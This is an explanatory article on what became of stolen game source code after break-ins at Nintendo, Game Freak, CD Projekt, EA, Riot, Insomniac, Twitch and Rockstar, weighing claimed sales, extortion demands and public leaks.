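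A simpler explanation, that more people had copies by 2020, may account for just as much. Every time a holder shares a copy, another person has to keep the secret, and fans had been passing copies around for two years. Once some files are released, holders also have less reason to keep the rest private, since a file loses its rarity if someone else posts it first. Arresting Clark did not remove the copies on other people's computers. A forum user replying to Unused Trainer (2019), in *Someone has found a method to find wild Pokémon in Spaceworld 97*, wrote that a legal order had compromised all of the original leaker's data but that Ganix had shared everything he was given. The user could not say whether more would come.

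No ransom demand or threat appears in these accounts, so the long series of postings does not count as a staged release in the sense used here. Money comes up only in connection with Helix Chamber's release, which followed a charity livestream where viewers gave small sums to see creature descriptions that turned out to be fan-made.

The code's age made it easier to post. Source code for a 1999 Game Boy game can't spoil a launch or help anyone cheat in a current online game, so the holders had less reason to worry about doing harm. It also appealed to fans curious about how the games were made, though less to emulator developers, who mostly refuse to use leaked code. A poster who wants approval also does better with old files. VGDensetsu contrasts the warm welcome for the gigaleak with the anger in April 2020, when an early version of *The Last of Us Part II* leaked weeks before release.

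The Pokémon source code came out roughly in the order the games were released, from *Blue* in April to the more recent *Sun* and *Moon* in October, with *Emerald* the main exception. The posters may have planned this, starting with what seemed least harmful, or they may have received the files in that order.

VGDensetsu disputes that old files are harmless. Nintendo often returns to ideas it has shelved. The Mii characters of 2006, for example, began as a demo for a Japanese disk drive of the 1980s. The leaked archives also contained private conversations between employees, some about sexual harassment, and publishing them was as unkind to the people concerned as if the files had been recent.

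### The Game Freak theft

The holders of a later Pokémon collection were more open about what they would post and what they would keep. Game Freak, the studio that makes the main Pokémon games, discovered a break-in in August 2024 and disclosed it in a notice dated October 10. The notice confirmed that the thieves had obtained 2,606 items of personal information about current and former staff. Engadget's *Massive Pokémon leak exposes beta designs, source codes and plans* notes that the statement did not mention the game files, most of which seem to have gone online just after it. Fans called the leak the "teraleak". INCIBE's *Game Freak data leak* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that 1.8 terabytes were taken and that Game Freak would not answer questions about source code.

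The posted code again belonged to older games. Otaku USA Magazine lists *HeartGold*, *SoulSilver*, *Black 2* and *White 2*, none of which were in the 2020 Nintendo leaks. The posted material also included internal documents, early designs and the code names of future projects. According to a Nintendo court filing described by Kotaku, a Discord user called GameFreakOUT shared a link to files along with the word "enjoy".

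The leaker claimed to have much newer material too. In October 2024 Nintendo Life reported a claim that the person had a playable build of *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, then a year from release, and did not intend to share it. Bitdefender's *Hackers breach Pokémon game developer, source code and personal information leaks online* mentions a promise not to spoil upcoming games. There were also claims about the source code of *Z-A* and the next generation of games, but GamesRadar+'s *The massive Pokemon leak reportedly unveiled the source code for Pokemon Legends* (2024) found no hard evidence that this code was online and repeated a rumor that its holder was waiting for the games to come out.

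In November 2024 the leakers said they were going offline because Nintendo was looking for them. GamesRadar+'s *Massive Pokemon leak is over for now* quotes them as saying the promised data would come out "at a later date". In April 2025 Nintendo asked an American court to make Discord identify GameFreakOUT. Nwaenie's *Pokémon Leaker Targeted in Nintendo U.S. Subpoena Request to Discord* reports that the court agreed within three days and gave Discord until May 7 to reply. The *Z-A* code was still unpublished then, according to 80 Level's *Nintendo is trying to track down the Discord user*.

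The source code for *Pokémon Legends: Z-A* came out in October 2025, days before the game went on sale. The A.V. Club's *Massive Pokémon Leaks Details Future Games, Budgets, And More* (2025) attributes the release to the hacker behind the 2024 leak and says it included the source code and early builds of *Z-A*, along with budgets and plans for the next five years of games. Nintendo Life (2025) described the results as "all out there". The hacker had held back the most sensitive files for about a year, then posted them slightly before the date the rumor had suggested. The *Z-A* code was still withheld in the summer of 2025, so any classification made then was out of date by autumn.

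The next generation of games, *Pokémon Winds* and *Waves*, also leaked that October. Days earlier, a hacking group called Crimson Collective had claimed to have broken into Nintendo, but GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo downplays claims of another hack* treats the two incidents as unrelated and quotes Nintendo's denial that any development information had leaked in the claimed break-in. The Observer's *Is anything a secret anymore?* (2026) remarks that some fans had long known about the new games when Nintendo announced them on February 27, 2026. But The A.V. Club names source code only for *Z-A*, so if the hacker did take the code for *Winds* and *Waves*, it was probably still in private hands after the October release.

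## Was CD Projekt's stolen code really sold, and what do other extortionists do with game code?

The thieves probably did not sell CD Projekt's code on the terms they announced, and they may not have sold it at all. On February 11, 2021, two days after CD Projekt disclosed the break-in, someone wrote on a crime forum that a buyer had made a good offer for the studio's source code, on condition that nobody else received it. About a month later, what appeared to be the same group was sharing locked copies and asking $10,000 for each password. No buyer has come forward. The code of *Gwent*, *Thronebreaker* and *The Witcher 3* has since become public, and an unlocked copy of the *Cyberpunk 2077* code exists.

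### Three days in February

CD Projekt announced on Tuesday, February 9, that intruders had copied some of its data and encrypted drives on its network. Many ransomware groups copy a victim's files before locking them, so that they can charge both for the key and for keeping the files private. CD Projekt restored some of its data from backups, according to Computing's *Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3 source code reportedly sold*, but the thieves still had their copies.

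The attackers' note gave CD Projekt 48 hours to reach an agreement, and threatened to sell or leak the source code and accounting, legal and staff documents if it didn't. The company refused. VGC's *Stolen Cyberpunk and Witcher data reportedly sold after ‘$7 million auction’* reports that the company said it was preparing for a release by contacting anyone the breach might affect.

The thieves had little reason to wait after CD Projekt publicly refused their demands. Inven Global's *Cyberpunk 2077's hacked and stolen source code reportedly sold* dates the leak of the code for *Gwent*, the studio's online card game, to Wednesday, February 10. Ehrhardt (2021) wrote in *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold* that the group had apparently posted the full *Gwent* code on a hacking forum. The best evidence that these files were real came from CD Projekt, which soon used American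 copyright law to have Twitter posts linking to them taken down. In one notice, quoted in Game Informer's *CD Projekt Red Targets Twitter Users Sharing Links To Source Codes* (2021), the company described the files as "Illegally obtained source code of Gwent".

The *Gwent* posting may have served as a free sample, since potential bidders could use it to check that the thieves really had accessed CD Projekt's source code. *Gwent* was free to play, so its code was probably worth less than that of the big single-player games.

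The auction listing was already up on Exploit, a Russian-language forum for criminals. Bidding was to open at $1 million at 13:00 Moscow time on Thursday, February 11, according to Vumetric's *Hacker Sets Alleged Auction for Witcher 3 Source Code* (2021). Bidders had to deposit 0.1 bitcoin, then worth about $4,500. Statt's *Cyberpunk and Witcher hackers auction off stolen source code* reported that bids would rise in steps of $500,000 and that $7 million would buy everything outright. The seller offered internal documents and the full source code of *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3*, a then-unreleased version of *The Witcher 3* with improved lighting, and *Thronebreaker*, a single-player game related to *Gwent*.

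The seller closed the auction on the day it was due to open. MCV's *CD Projekt Red’s stolen data has reportedly been sold* quotes the closing post in rough translation: "An offer was received outside the forum that satisfied us". The seller added that the offer barred further distribution, so the lot had to come off the forum. The Verge's *Cyberpunk 2077 studio’s hacked data has reportedly been sold* reports that the buyer requested the closure.

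### What KELA and vx-underground saw

News of the sale came almost entirely from KELA, a company that monitors crime forums for its clients, and vx-underground, a group that collects malware and posts security news on Twitter. KELA saw the listing, the sample files and the closing post, and published screenshots. vx-underground later posted a screenshot in which one of the hackers confirmed that the auction was over.

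Neither saw a buyer, a price or a payment. In a post reproduced by Engadget (2021), KELA was careful to write that the auction had closed and that the hackers had "just announced" an offer. Viktoria Kivilevich, a KELA analyst, told IGN that all the data seemed to have been sold in one lot, according to Gamepressure. This may not be further evidence of a deal, since the closing post could have been its only basis.

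The claim became firmer as others repeated it. vx-underground's post began with the words "Rumors suggest", which Ehrhardt reproduces. Computing quotes the same sentence without those words, so the rumor reads like a confirmation. PCGamesInsider.biz's *Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3's source code apparently sold at hacker auction* presumed that the data had sold for $7 million because that was the price for an immediate purchase. That was only an asking price, though, and the thieves never said what they had received.

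KELA had reasons to think the auction was genuine. The seller admitted only bidders with a deposit and offered to use a guarantor, a trusted forum member who holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Both are common ways for sellers to show they are serious. Together with the *Gwent* code, they make it very likely that the seller had CD Projekt's files and hoped to be paid for them. But they are much weaker evidence that anyone paid. The supposed offer came from outside the forum, so the buyer would not have had to put down a deposit or use the guarantor.

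### Was there a buyer?

It is hard to think of anyone who would have paid $1 million or more for the code. Computing and Ehrhardt both mention speculation about a rival company, a government and CD Projekt itself as possible buyers. One of Ehrhardt's readers pointed out that a rival that built the code into its own game would risk an enormous lawsuit. Nobody has explained why a government would want the code for *The Witcher 3*. CD Projekt had the strongest motive, but it had just said publicly that it would not pay. An anonymous commenter on TechPowerUp added that paying would have been pointless, since the seller probably had several backups and could sell them again.

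The usual criminal customers had little to gain either. People who make cheats will pay for the code of a competitive online game, but the games in the auction were single-player, and the thieves had already given away the code of the studio's online game. Pirates did not need source code, because CD Projekt sold its games without copy protection. Small developers do not usually have a million dollars to spend on stolen files, though DSOGaming, a PC games site, later guessed that they would benefit most from the *Witcher 3* code, because they could study how the studio had built its scripts and graphics.

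The same TechPowerUp commenter found it easier to believe that the seller had invented a buyer to save face. An auction without bids would have shown future victims that the group's stolen goods were worth little, whereas nobody could disprove a private deal. However, the seller closed the auction within a day or two of advertising it, which is very early to give up. The seller may have done so because nobody had put down a deposit by the opening time, or because a real offer did arrive.

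A later announcement makes a genuine exclusive sale look less likely. In March 2021, researchers at the security company Emsisoft found it on a site in Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted. The site probably belonged to HelloKitty, the ransomware group Emsisoft had already linked to the attack. ITPro's *Hackers auction stolen CD Projekt data with 'charity fundraiser'* reports that the hackers were offering archive passwords for $10,000 each, as rewards for donations to what they called charity. The passwords would open the source code and art of *The Witcher 3*, *Cyberpunk 2077* and other games. Company reports would go to the media but not to the public.

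Emsisoft dated the group's public torrent to March 13, 30 days after the supposed sale. If someone had paid at least $1 million for exclusive possession, the thieves broke their promise. They may have cheated the buyer, as criminals sometimes do, or a member who had received no share of the money could have acted alone. Still, $10,000 is 1 percent of the opening price, and a group that had just earned $1 million or more seems less likely to go to this trouble for it. The sale was more likely invented than a real exclusive deal, although a cheated buyer would have had good reason to keep quiet.

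### The locked archives

The collection reached a wider audience through another criminal group. In April 2021 Babuk, a ransomware operation, announced that it would stop encrypting victims' files and instead publish stolen data, including data from groups without their own websites. On May 31 its site reappeared as Payload Bin, with CD Projekt as the only leak listed and a promise of all the source code. In *Babuk re-organizes as Payload Bin, offers its first leak*, Dissent (2021) asked what had become of the sale that was supposed to rule out further distribution.

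The release followed within days. An analyst at Digital Shadows, a company that tracks stolen data, put it at just over 300 GB, according to Vumetric's *Cyberpunk 2077 Hacked Data Circulating Online* (2021). By the end of that year, the FBI was reporting that when victims did not pay, HelloKitty usually posted their data through Babuk's site or sold it, according to Bisson (2021), writing for IBM.

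Most of the archives had passwords, however. VGC's *Stolen CD Projekt data including Cyberpunk’s source code has reportedly leaked* explains that the group had left the software development kits for the PlayStation 4 and 5, the Switch and the Xbox Series X unlocked to prove that the leak was real. Console makers give studios these kits in confidence so they can write games for the hardware. The first files that anyone could open therefore largely belonged to Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft. VGC says a password cost a $10 donation, but this is probably a mistake for the "10k$" that ITPro quotes from the hackers' announcement.

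In its June 10 *Security breach update*, CD Projekt said it had reason to believe that internal data from the attack was circulating on the internet. It could not confirm the exact contents, but thought they might include "data related to our games" and details of current and former staff. In February, it had told former employees that it had no evidence of access to their personal data. The company also warned that someone might have altered the files. PC Gamer's *CD Projekt confirms stolen source code is being circulated online* (2021) was right about the circulation, but its headline goes too far, because the company did not mention source code in the update.

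Some independent evidence suggests that the collection was genuine. Several joke videos of *Cyberpunk 2077* bugs, made inside the studio before the game's troubled launch, surfaced that June. A CD Projekt producer, Slava Lukyanenka, confirmed they were real, according to PC Gamer's *CD Projekt created comedy bug reels before Cyberpunk 2077's release*. Even people without the password could see the names of the files in the archives, and fans counted 861,255 files and folders in the *Cyberpunk* part alone, according to The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Cyberpunk 2077*. The list doesn't prove what the files contain, but a hoaxer would have had to invent a very large number of names.

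Accounts differ on whether the public could read the code in 2021. PC Gamer, relying on DataBreaches.net, reported that someone had cracked the passwords or was sharing them, and concluded that anyone who wanted access could get it. But DSOGaming later wrote that most people who downloaded the archives couldn't unpack them. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different archives. The Cutting Room Floor says an unlocked copy of the *Cyberpunk 2077* code exists alongside the locked set, but mentions no such copy for the other games. It doesn't say when the unlocked copy appeared or how many people have it.

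### What opened in 2024

The *Witcher 3* code became accessible in April 2024, more than three years after the theft, when a person who claimed to have created HelloKitty published passwords for the old CD Projekt archives. The release celebrated the operation's new name, HelloGookie, and the launch of its new site. Toulas, writing for the security news site BleepingComputer, reported that the passwords were for *Gwent*, *The Witcher 3* and Red Engine, the software on which CD Projekt built its games. DSOGaming tested the passwords and confirmed they worked for both versions of *The Witcher 3*, for *Gwent* and for *Thronebreaker*.

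The group still wanted money for the *Cyberpunk 2077* code. It promised to publish another password for every $10,000 it received in donations, according to heise's *Ransomware*. *Cyberpunk*, the most famous game, would be unlocked last, at $40,000, which donors had apparently not yet reached. They had little reason to pay for it, since an unlocked copy of that code already existed.

A group of programmers was already working on the files. One of them, who used the name Sventek, told Toulas that the leak included ready-made programs for starting a developer's version of *The Witcher 3*, and that the group was trying to compile the game from its source code. Sventek said they had already done this with *Cyberpunk 2077*. If so, they could read that code before the 2024 passwords came out. Nobody outside the group seems to have checked the claim, but it is consistent with there being an unlocked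 copy.

| Game | February to June 2021 | By April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Gwent* | Posted openly in February; CD Projekt confirmed it as genuine | Open to anyone |
| *The Witcher 3*, both versions | Downloadable but locked | Open to anyone |
| *Thronebreaker* | Downloadable but locked | Open to anyone |
| *Cyberpunk 2077* | Downloadable but locked; reports of cracked or shared passwords | Password still withheld; a separate unlocked copy exists |

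Under the test for public circulation, a locked archive counts only once a stranger can open it without paying. The source code for *The Witcher 3* therefore became public in 2024, although many headlines announced the leak in 2021. The *Cyberpunk 2077* code has certainly circulated privately. It may have been public since June 2021, but the only evidence for that is one news site's account of the passwords.

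It is also unclear how much of the stolen collection is now public. Digital Shadows put its size at about 300 GB in 2021, heise found 750 GB on offer in 2024, and Sventek said the data came to 450 GB after unpacking. Files normally grow when unpacked, so these figures cannot all be for the same set of files.

### Why a promise of exclusivity is hard to enforce

A buyer of stolen files has no good way to make sure that the seller keeps no copy. Even if the seller deletes the remaining files on video, the buyer can't know whether there is a backup on another machine. The buyer also can't go to court, because the deal is a crime and the seller is anonymous.

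A forum guarantor can hold the money until the code arrives, and the buyer can check that it is the right code. But nobody can confirm that the seller will never share it, because that promise has no end date, and a guarantor who waited for proof would have to keep the money forever.

Reputation gives the seller some reason to honor the deal, since a criminal who cheats one customer may lose the next. This incentive is weaker when the seller can change names, as HelloKitty did, or when a leak could have come from several people. In a ransomware group, the people who write the malware, break in and run the website may all have had access to the files. After a leak, each can blame the others or the buyer. Axel Gembe's story about the *Half-Life 2* code involves only one friend breaking a promise. A buyer in 2021 would have had to trust everyone in the group, including members the seller had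 not mentioned.

These doubts should also lower the price. As an invented example, suppose code is worth $5 million to a buyer if it stays exclusive and $500,000 if it leaks. A buyer who sees an 80 percent chance of a leak should offer no more than $1.4 million, which is 20 percent of $5 million plus 80 percent of $500,000. The less a buyer trusts the seller, the closer the price falls to the value of leaked code, which is small for most games.

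A company that pays a ransom to keep its code private is also relying on a promise from someone it cannot identify. The person behind HelloGookie still had CD Projekt's passwords after three years.

### Electronic Arts, Riot Games and Insomniac Games

The theft from Electronic Arts (EA), publisher of the *FIFA* football games, is the clearest evidence that stolen game code can fail to sell. In June 2021 thieves advertised about 780 GB of EA's data for $28 million, including the source code of *FIFA 21* and of Frostbite, the engine used in many EA games. EA confirmed that some source code and tools had been stolen and said that the intruders had not accessed any player data. When no buyer appeared, the thieves demanded money from EA to keep the files private, but EA did not pay. In July they posted a sample of about 1.3 GB and, about two weeks later, what seems to have been the whole collection,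 including the *FIFA 21* source code.

The EA thieves tried to sell the stolen files before they tried to extort the company, the reverse of what happened at CD Projekt, and they ended up giving the files away. In theory, a buyer could have used them, because *FIFA* is played online for money and its players buy cheats and in-game currency. Even so, nobody seems to have offered a price that satisfied the thieves.

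Riot Games had even more to fear from a private sale. In January 2023 it confirmed that thieves had taken the source code of *League of Legends*, its sister game *Teamfight Tactics* and an older cheat-detection program. The thieves demanded $10 million, and Riot publicly refused to pay. Within days someone was offering the code at auction for at least $1 million. No public posting of the code or proof of a sale has come to light since.

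That silence may mean the code was sold privately. *League of Legends* is a competitive online game with a huge audience, so cheat makers had a use for the code, and a buyer among them would have kept it secret. It could also mean the thieves failed to sell the code and lost interest, since Riot updates the game constantly and the stolen version would have lost value every month. The case belongs under "withheld", though outsiders cannot confirm or rule out a private sale.

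Insomniac Games, the Sony-owned studio behind the *Spider-Man* games for PlayStation, lost far more than code. In December 2023 the ransomware group Rhysida gave the studio a week and put its data up for auction at a starting price of 50 bitcoin, then about $2 million. After the week ended, Rhysida published more than 1.3 million files, about 1.67 terabytes. It described them as the data it had not sold, implying that it had found a buyer for the rest, but as with CD Projekt, only the thieves said there had been a sale.

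Insomniac confirmed that the stolen data included personal information about its staff and early material from *Marvel's Wolverine*, a game still years from release. The leak made unfinished builds public, and fans used leaked files to make an unofficial PC version of *Spider-Man 2*. It is less clear whether those files included the game's source code, because some accounts say the PC version was built from source code and others say it was based on an internal build. Insomniac did not mention source code in its statement, so the incident is best counted as a public leak of builds and documents, with a leak of source code probable at most.

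| Victim | Demand | Response | Final outcome for the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD Projekt, 2021 | Agreement within 48 hours | Refused | Public for three games; *Cyberpunk 2077* partly uncertain |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | $28 million from a buyer, then money from EA | Did not pay | Public, including *FIFA 21* |
| Riot Games, 2023 | $10 million | Refused | No known posting; possible private sale |
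| Insomniac Games, 2023 | 50 bitcoin, about $2 million | Did not pay | Builds and documents public; source code unclear |

In all four cases the thieves tried to sell the data, and no one outside the group has confirmed a buyer in any of them. Stolen game code may still sell without outsiders knowing. Winnti's thefts, for instance, went unnoticed for years, and their proceeds would not show up in a forum auction. But a public auction seems a poor way to sell game code, because the people most able to pay have legal reasons not to bid, and those who would use it illegally can often wait for it to leak.

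All four companies also refused or failed to pay, which probably reflects how we learn about such cases. If any studio has paid quickly and got what it paid for, it had no reason to announce it and the thieves had no reason to post its files, so the case would be missing from a list drawn from the news. The four cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when a company doesn't pay than of how extortion usually ends.

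### Warhorse Studios

The outcome of the most recent break-in of this kind is not yet known. On October 27, 2026, Warhorse Studios, the Czech developer of *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*, confirmed that someone had gained unauthorized access to its systems. GamesRadar+'s *Kingdom Come* quotes its chief executive calling this "a serious incident". The studio brought in security specialists and declined interviews while they investigated.

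The attack on the *Kingdom Come* studio may not be an extortion case. According to Antipov (2026), in *Создателей Kingdom Come взломали. Хакеры добрались до внутренних данных студии*, as of October 30 there was no public confirmation of a ransom demand or encrypted files, and no group had a confirmed link to the attack. There was also no information that the intruders had reached source code or working builds. Antipov points out that access to company data does not prove that anyone copied it.

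Warhorse would be an attractive target because code or builds from either of the games it is working on would interest many people. The two games, both announced in May 2026, are another *Kingdom Come* game and a role-playing game based on *The Lord of the Rings*.

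## Why was Twitch's code given away at once in 2021?

Whoever posted Twitch's code apparently wanted to embarrass the company, which required making the files public. On October 6, 2021, an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to a torrent of about 125 GB. Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* quotes the post: "Jeff Bezos paid $970 million for this. We're giving it away FOR FREE." Amazon, which Bezos founded, bought Twitch for that amount in 2014.

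The thief seems to have had the files for only a few days. According to a company source cited in VGC's *The entirety of Twitch has reportedly been leaked*, Twitch believed someone had obtained the data as recently as that Monday. If so, about two days passed between the theft and the release, compared with nearly two weeks for *Half-Life 2* and two years for much of the Nintendo collection.

Twitch is a streaming service, but it is close enough to the game business to count here. Houssard, Pilati and colleagues (2023), in *Monetization in online streaming platforms*, describe it as "primarily focused on gaming" and possibly the largest online gaming community ever. The stolen files also included Twitch's software for game consoles and code for an unreleased game store. Still, someone who downloads Twitch's code gets none of its streamers or viewers, whereas a game's source code may be enough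 to get the game running, as Axel Gembe did. A count limited to companies that make games would leave Twitch out.

### What the torrent contained

The poster claimed to be releasing source code from almost 6,000 of Twitch's internal repositories, where its programmers stored their projects using Git, a version control system similar to Perforce. The Record's *Twitch source code and business data leaked on 4chan* (2021) reprints the poster's list. It starts with all of Twitch's website code and its history from the early days, followed by the phone, desktop and console apps, internal services, and the code of other properties such as IGDB, a games database. The list also includes an unreleased Steam competitor from Amazon's game studio, tools Twitch's security staff used to practice attacks on their own systems, and records of payments to streamers since 2019.

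Twitch confirmed only part of this. At first it acknowledged just the breach. On October 15, Twitch (2021) described the exposed data as mainly documents from its source code repository, along with "a subset of creator payout data". It did not say whether the code was complete or mention the game store.

Reporters and researchers found evidence for much of the rest. VGC confirmed that anyone could download the files, so the code was public on the first day. The Record downloaded parts of the torrent and found code for Twitch's login system, along with diagrams of possible attacks that Twitch's security team had drawn. VGC reported that the game store was code-named Vapor and was apparently meant to include many of Twitch's features.

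Some recipients also confirmed that the payment records were accurate. In *Twitch confirms massive data breach*, Tidy and Molloy quote a *Fortnite* streamer who told BBC News that the list "got my figure 100% correct", and a second streamer also called the figures accurate. Platformer reported that the news site Vice compared the records with its own channel's earnings and found that they matched.

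GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding passwords and digital keys left in source code, searched all the repositories. It counted about 3 million documents, totaling 200 GB unpacked, and nearly 6,600 apparent passwords and keys. GitGuardian did not test whether any of them worked, to avoid interfering with the investigation, so some may have been out of date or never real. The company also has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, but its count of repositories matches the poster's.

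VGC's article gives the torrent's size as both 125 and 128 GB, while Vice reported 135 GB. Part of the difference may arise because some computers use a larger gigabyte than the standard one, and 125 of the larger units equal about 134 standard ones.

### How Twitch explained the leak

Twitch said it had exposed data to the internet through an error in a server configuration change, and that "a malicious third party" had then gained access to it. The case slightly resembles that of the 2026 Steam archive, but Twitch called the access improper and unauthorized, and its internal code was never meant for customers. It is reasonable to count the case as theft, even though the thief may not have had to break through any defenses.

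One mistake could expose a great deal because so many Twitch employees apparently had access to its code. Former engineers told Platformer that every engineer could copy every repository and that Twitch had no effective protection against data theft by employees. That might suggest an inside job, but Twitch's reference to a third party points to an outsider. GitGuardian, however, saw signs that Twitch used security tools and said that the number of secrets was normal for so much code.

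Early reports that passwords had leaked were probably wrong. On the first day, a Twitter user claimed that the torrent included encrypted passwords, and Trend Micro's *Twitch Confirms Huge Data Leak* (2021) repeated this as a possibility. The Record found no personal details of users in the parts it had seen. Twitch first said it had no indication that login details were exposed, and by October 15 it was confident that nobody had accessed the systems that store them. It also said the thief had not obtained bank information or full credit card numbers, which Twitch does not store. As a precaution, it reset every stream key, the code that connects a streamer's broadcasting software to their channel.

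In the same statement, Twitch said that the leak affected "a small fraction of users" and that the impact on customers was minimal. Chalk pointed out in *Twitch says passwords were not exposed in last week's massive security breach* that this assessment covered only the files already exposed, so Twitch could revise it if worse material appeared later. Chalk also relayed a complaint that the leak had revealed payments to 10,000 streamers, which is a lot of people even if they are a small fraction of all users.

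The true number of people affected was evidently higher. In November 2024, Turkey's data protection authority fined Twitch 2 million lira, about $58,000, after finding that the breach had affected 35,274 people in Turkey alone (Sevgili, 2024, *Turkey fines Amazon's Twitch 2 million lira for data breach*). Either the payment records covered many more people than the 10,000 top earners on the public lists, or the files contained other personal data. Twitch could still be right that the fraction of users affected was small, since Houssard and colleagues put the number of streamers at 9.2 million, and viewers would add many more.

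Most of the fine was for poor security, and the rest was for failing to report the breach. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye fines Twitch 2 mln liras over data leak* adds that, according to the regulator, Twitch introduced measures only after the breach, though it should have had them in place before.

### What the poster wanted

The poster called Twitch's community "a disgusting toxic cesspool" and said the leak was meant "to foster more disruption and competition in the online video streaming space". According to Thubron's *Twitch reveals how it was hacked*, the post included the hashtag #DoBetterTwitch. Female and minority streamers had used it to protest hate raids, in which people program bots to flood a streamer's chat with abuse. On September 1, about five weeks before the leak, thousands of streamers stayed offline because they thought Twitch was doing too little about the raids.

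Computer Weekly's *Twitch data breach investigations continue* reports general agreement among outside experts that the attackers were almost certainly activists making a protest, not criminals looking for money. One expert argued that a ransomware group would also have encrypted Twitch's files. The lack of encryption is weak evidence, because thieves can demand money for copied files without encrypting anything.

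The poster gave the code away for free and no ransom demand has come to light, which is stronger evidence against extortion. An extortionist who posts the source code on the first day has much less left to threaten the victim with. A private demand is still possible, since CD Projekt's attackers allowed only 48 hours and Twitch has not said whether anyone asked it for money. But an extortionist whose victim had refused to pay would probably have mentioned it to warn future victims.

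The poster seems less likely to have been acting on behalf of the streamers. Publishing their incomes embarrassed some of them and, as The Record noted, could help criminals choose people to extort. Someone who wanted only to defend the streamers could have left out the income records, but the poster advertised those records with the line "Find out how much your favorite streamer is really making!"

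Platformer was wary of taking an anonymous hacker's word about motives, and a security consultant quoted by Verdict thought the poster might have wanted notoriety or revenge over the hate raids. Either would be a reason to publish the files quickly. Trend Micro observed that thieves with this much data usually post a small sample and offer the rest for sale. A person who wants to shame a company gains nothing from keeping the files exclusive and takes a risk by waiting, because Twitch might have found the exposed server and announced the problem itself, or the police might have found the thief.

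However, someone who wanted to do as much damage as possible might have kept the files secret. GitGuardian argues that an intruder who quietly used the keys in the code could have been much worse for Twitch than a public leak. It suggests that the poster did Twitch a favor, because other people had probably found the same server. There is no evidence that anyone else did, but the leak alerted Twitch, which fixed the server and reset the stream keys. Vice reported that when Twitch staff discovered an earlier break-in in October 2014, they concluded that it had gone unnoticed for at least eight months.

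### What happened to part two?

The poster labeled the torrent "part one", which seems to conflict with the idea that they had no reason to hold anything back. Five years later, no second part is known to have been released. The Turkish regulator's investigation, which ended in 2024, concerned a 125 GB leak, the same size as the original torrent.

The poster may have been bluffing. VGC noted that the post gave no details of what would come next, and the first part supposedly contained all of Twitch's code. A second part would have needed something else, such as users' data, and Twitch was confident that the thief had not reached the systems holding login details. Announcing a second part took little effort and gave Twitch and its users something to worry about. Alternatively, the poster may have had more files but decided, after seeing the size of the reaction, that it was safer to disappear.

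The source code therefore counts as public, but the thief may not have posted everything. If there was a second part, someone may still have it.

Nearly everything we know about the motive comes from one anonymous post. The thief is still unidentified, and no arrest or charge has come to light, so there is no confession or court record to compare with the stated motive, as there was with Gembe. The poster wrote "we", which could mean a group or one person posing as a group. The Record initially named Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers, as the source but later removed the claim.

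### Who wanted the files?

Most people were interested in the payments. Platformer reports that someone put a searchable ranking of streamers online almost immediately. It showed that 81 of them had earned at least $1 million from Twitch since August 2019, with CriticalRole, a channel about role-playing games, in first place at $9.6 million. Many news reports also focused on the payments, including Vanian's *Twitch data leak shows top game streamers earn big money* (2021). Three years later, Horetski's *Turkey fines Twitch over data breach that revealed top streamer income* still mentioned the incomes in its headline.

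Academics also used the payment data, and none of their work required the source code. Houssard and colleagues worked from lists that journalists and analysts had compiled, not from the torrent itself. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 if everyone earns the same to 1 if one person earns everything. It was 0.57 among the 10,000 top earners, and they estimated about 0.93 for all streamers. Within weeks of the leak, Masters of Media's *Analysing the Twitch Data Leak* (2021) set out to study the payment lists together with Twitch's moderation guidelines and part of a "do not ban" list. According to PC Gamer's *Twitch had a 'do not ban' list*, that list was about five years old and was meant to stop moderators from hastily banning prominent people over something minor.

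The list of incomes was easier to understand than the 6,000 repositories, which are of little use to anyone who can't program. A rival streaming company also had limited use for the code, since it would have run the same legal risk as a rival of CD Projekt. The payment records were probably more useful to competitors, although the head of one security company told Computer Weekly that the leak was like KFC losing its secret recipe. For example, YouTube was already offering streamers large sums to switch, and now it could see roughly what Twitch had been paying them.

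Some people may have used the code even though the public showed little interest in it. Anyone looking for security flaws or working keys would have had good reason to keep quiet, and another expert in Computer Weekly's report warned that anyone could now run automated security tests on Twitch's software. Such people might have paid for the code if the thief had offered it privately. But the poster didn't need buyers, or many readers who cared about the code, because the payment records were enough to draw attention to the whole torrent.

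## What became of the code taken from Rockstar in 2022?

The source code of *Grand Theft Auto V* (GTA 5) became public on Christmas Eve 2023, fifteen months after a British teenager, Arion Kurtaj, broke into Rockstar Games. Kurtaj also threatened to release the source code of GTA 6, but only samples of it are known to have come out. In 2026 CyberLeek, who seems to have no connection with him, posted footage and then an Xbox build of GTA 6, neither of which contains the game's source code.

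### The clips and the threat

Unlike the person who posted Twitch's code, Kurtaj wanted something from his victim before he published. He was 17 and already on bail for other hacking offenses. TechSpot's *Lapsus$ hacker pleads guilty to breaching Rockstar and leaking GTA 6 footage* reports that police had seized his computer and moved him to a hotel to protect him from rival hackers, who had threatened him over stolen Bitcoin. From the hotel he copied internal Rockstar data, including 90 clips with nearly an hour of gameplay from the unfinished GTA 6. He also got into Rockstar's staff chat on Slack and wrote that if the company did not contact him on the messaging app Telegram within 24 hours, "I will start releasing the source code".

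Kurtaj got nothing from Rockstar. TechSpot writes that the company never responded, while Shepard (2026), in *GTA 6 Hacker Pleads Guilty To Cybercrimes After Infamous 2022 Leak*, says it refused to negotiate. On September 18, 2022, Kurtaj posted the clips on a *Grand Theft Auto* fan forum under the name TeaPotUberHacker. Anyone could download them, so the footage was public from the first day. It revealed that one of the two main characters is a woman, which Rockstar had been saving for its marketing.

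Some forum members thought the clips were fake. Kurtaj answered with samples of source code and said he was also behind a recent break-in at Uber. He claimed to have the source code and art of GTA 5 and GTA 6, as well as a test build of GTA 6. The security site BleepingComputer reported at the time that he was inviting offers above $10,000 for the GTA 5 code but was not selling the GTA 6 code.

Selling only the GTA 5 code made sense because Kurtaj was using the GTA 6 code to threaten Rockstar, and the threat would have lost its force if a buyer could leak that code first. GTA 5 was nine years old, but its online mode still had a huge audience, so people who made cheats for it might have paid. Even so, the starting price of $10,000 was low compared with the $28 million that the people who stole from Electronic Arts had asked for a year earlier. Kurtaj had little time and no way to prove that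 he would not sell the same files twice. No sale by him has been confirmed.

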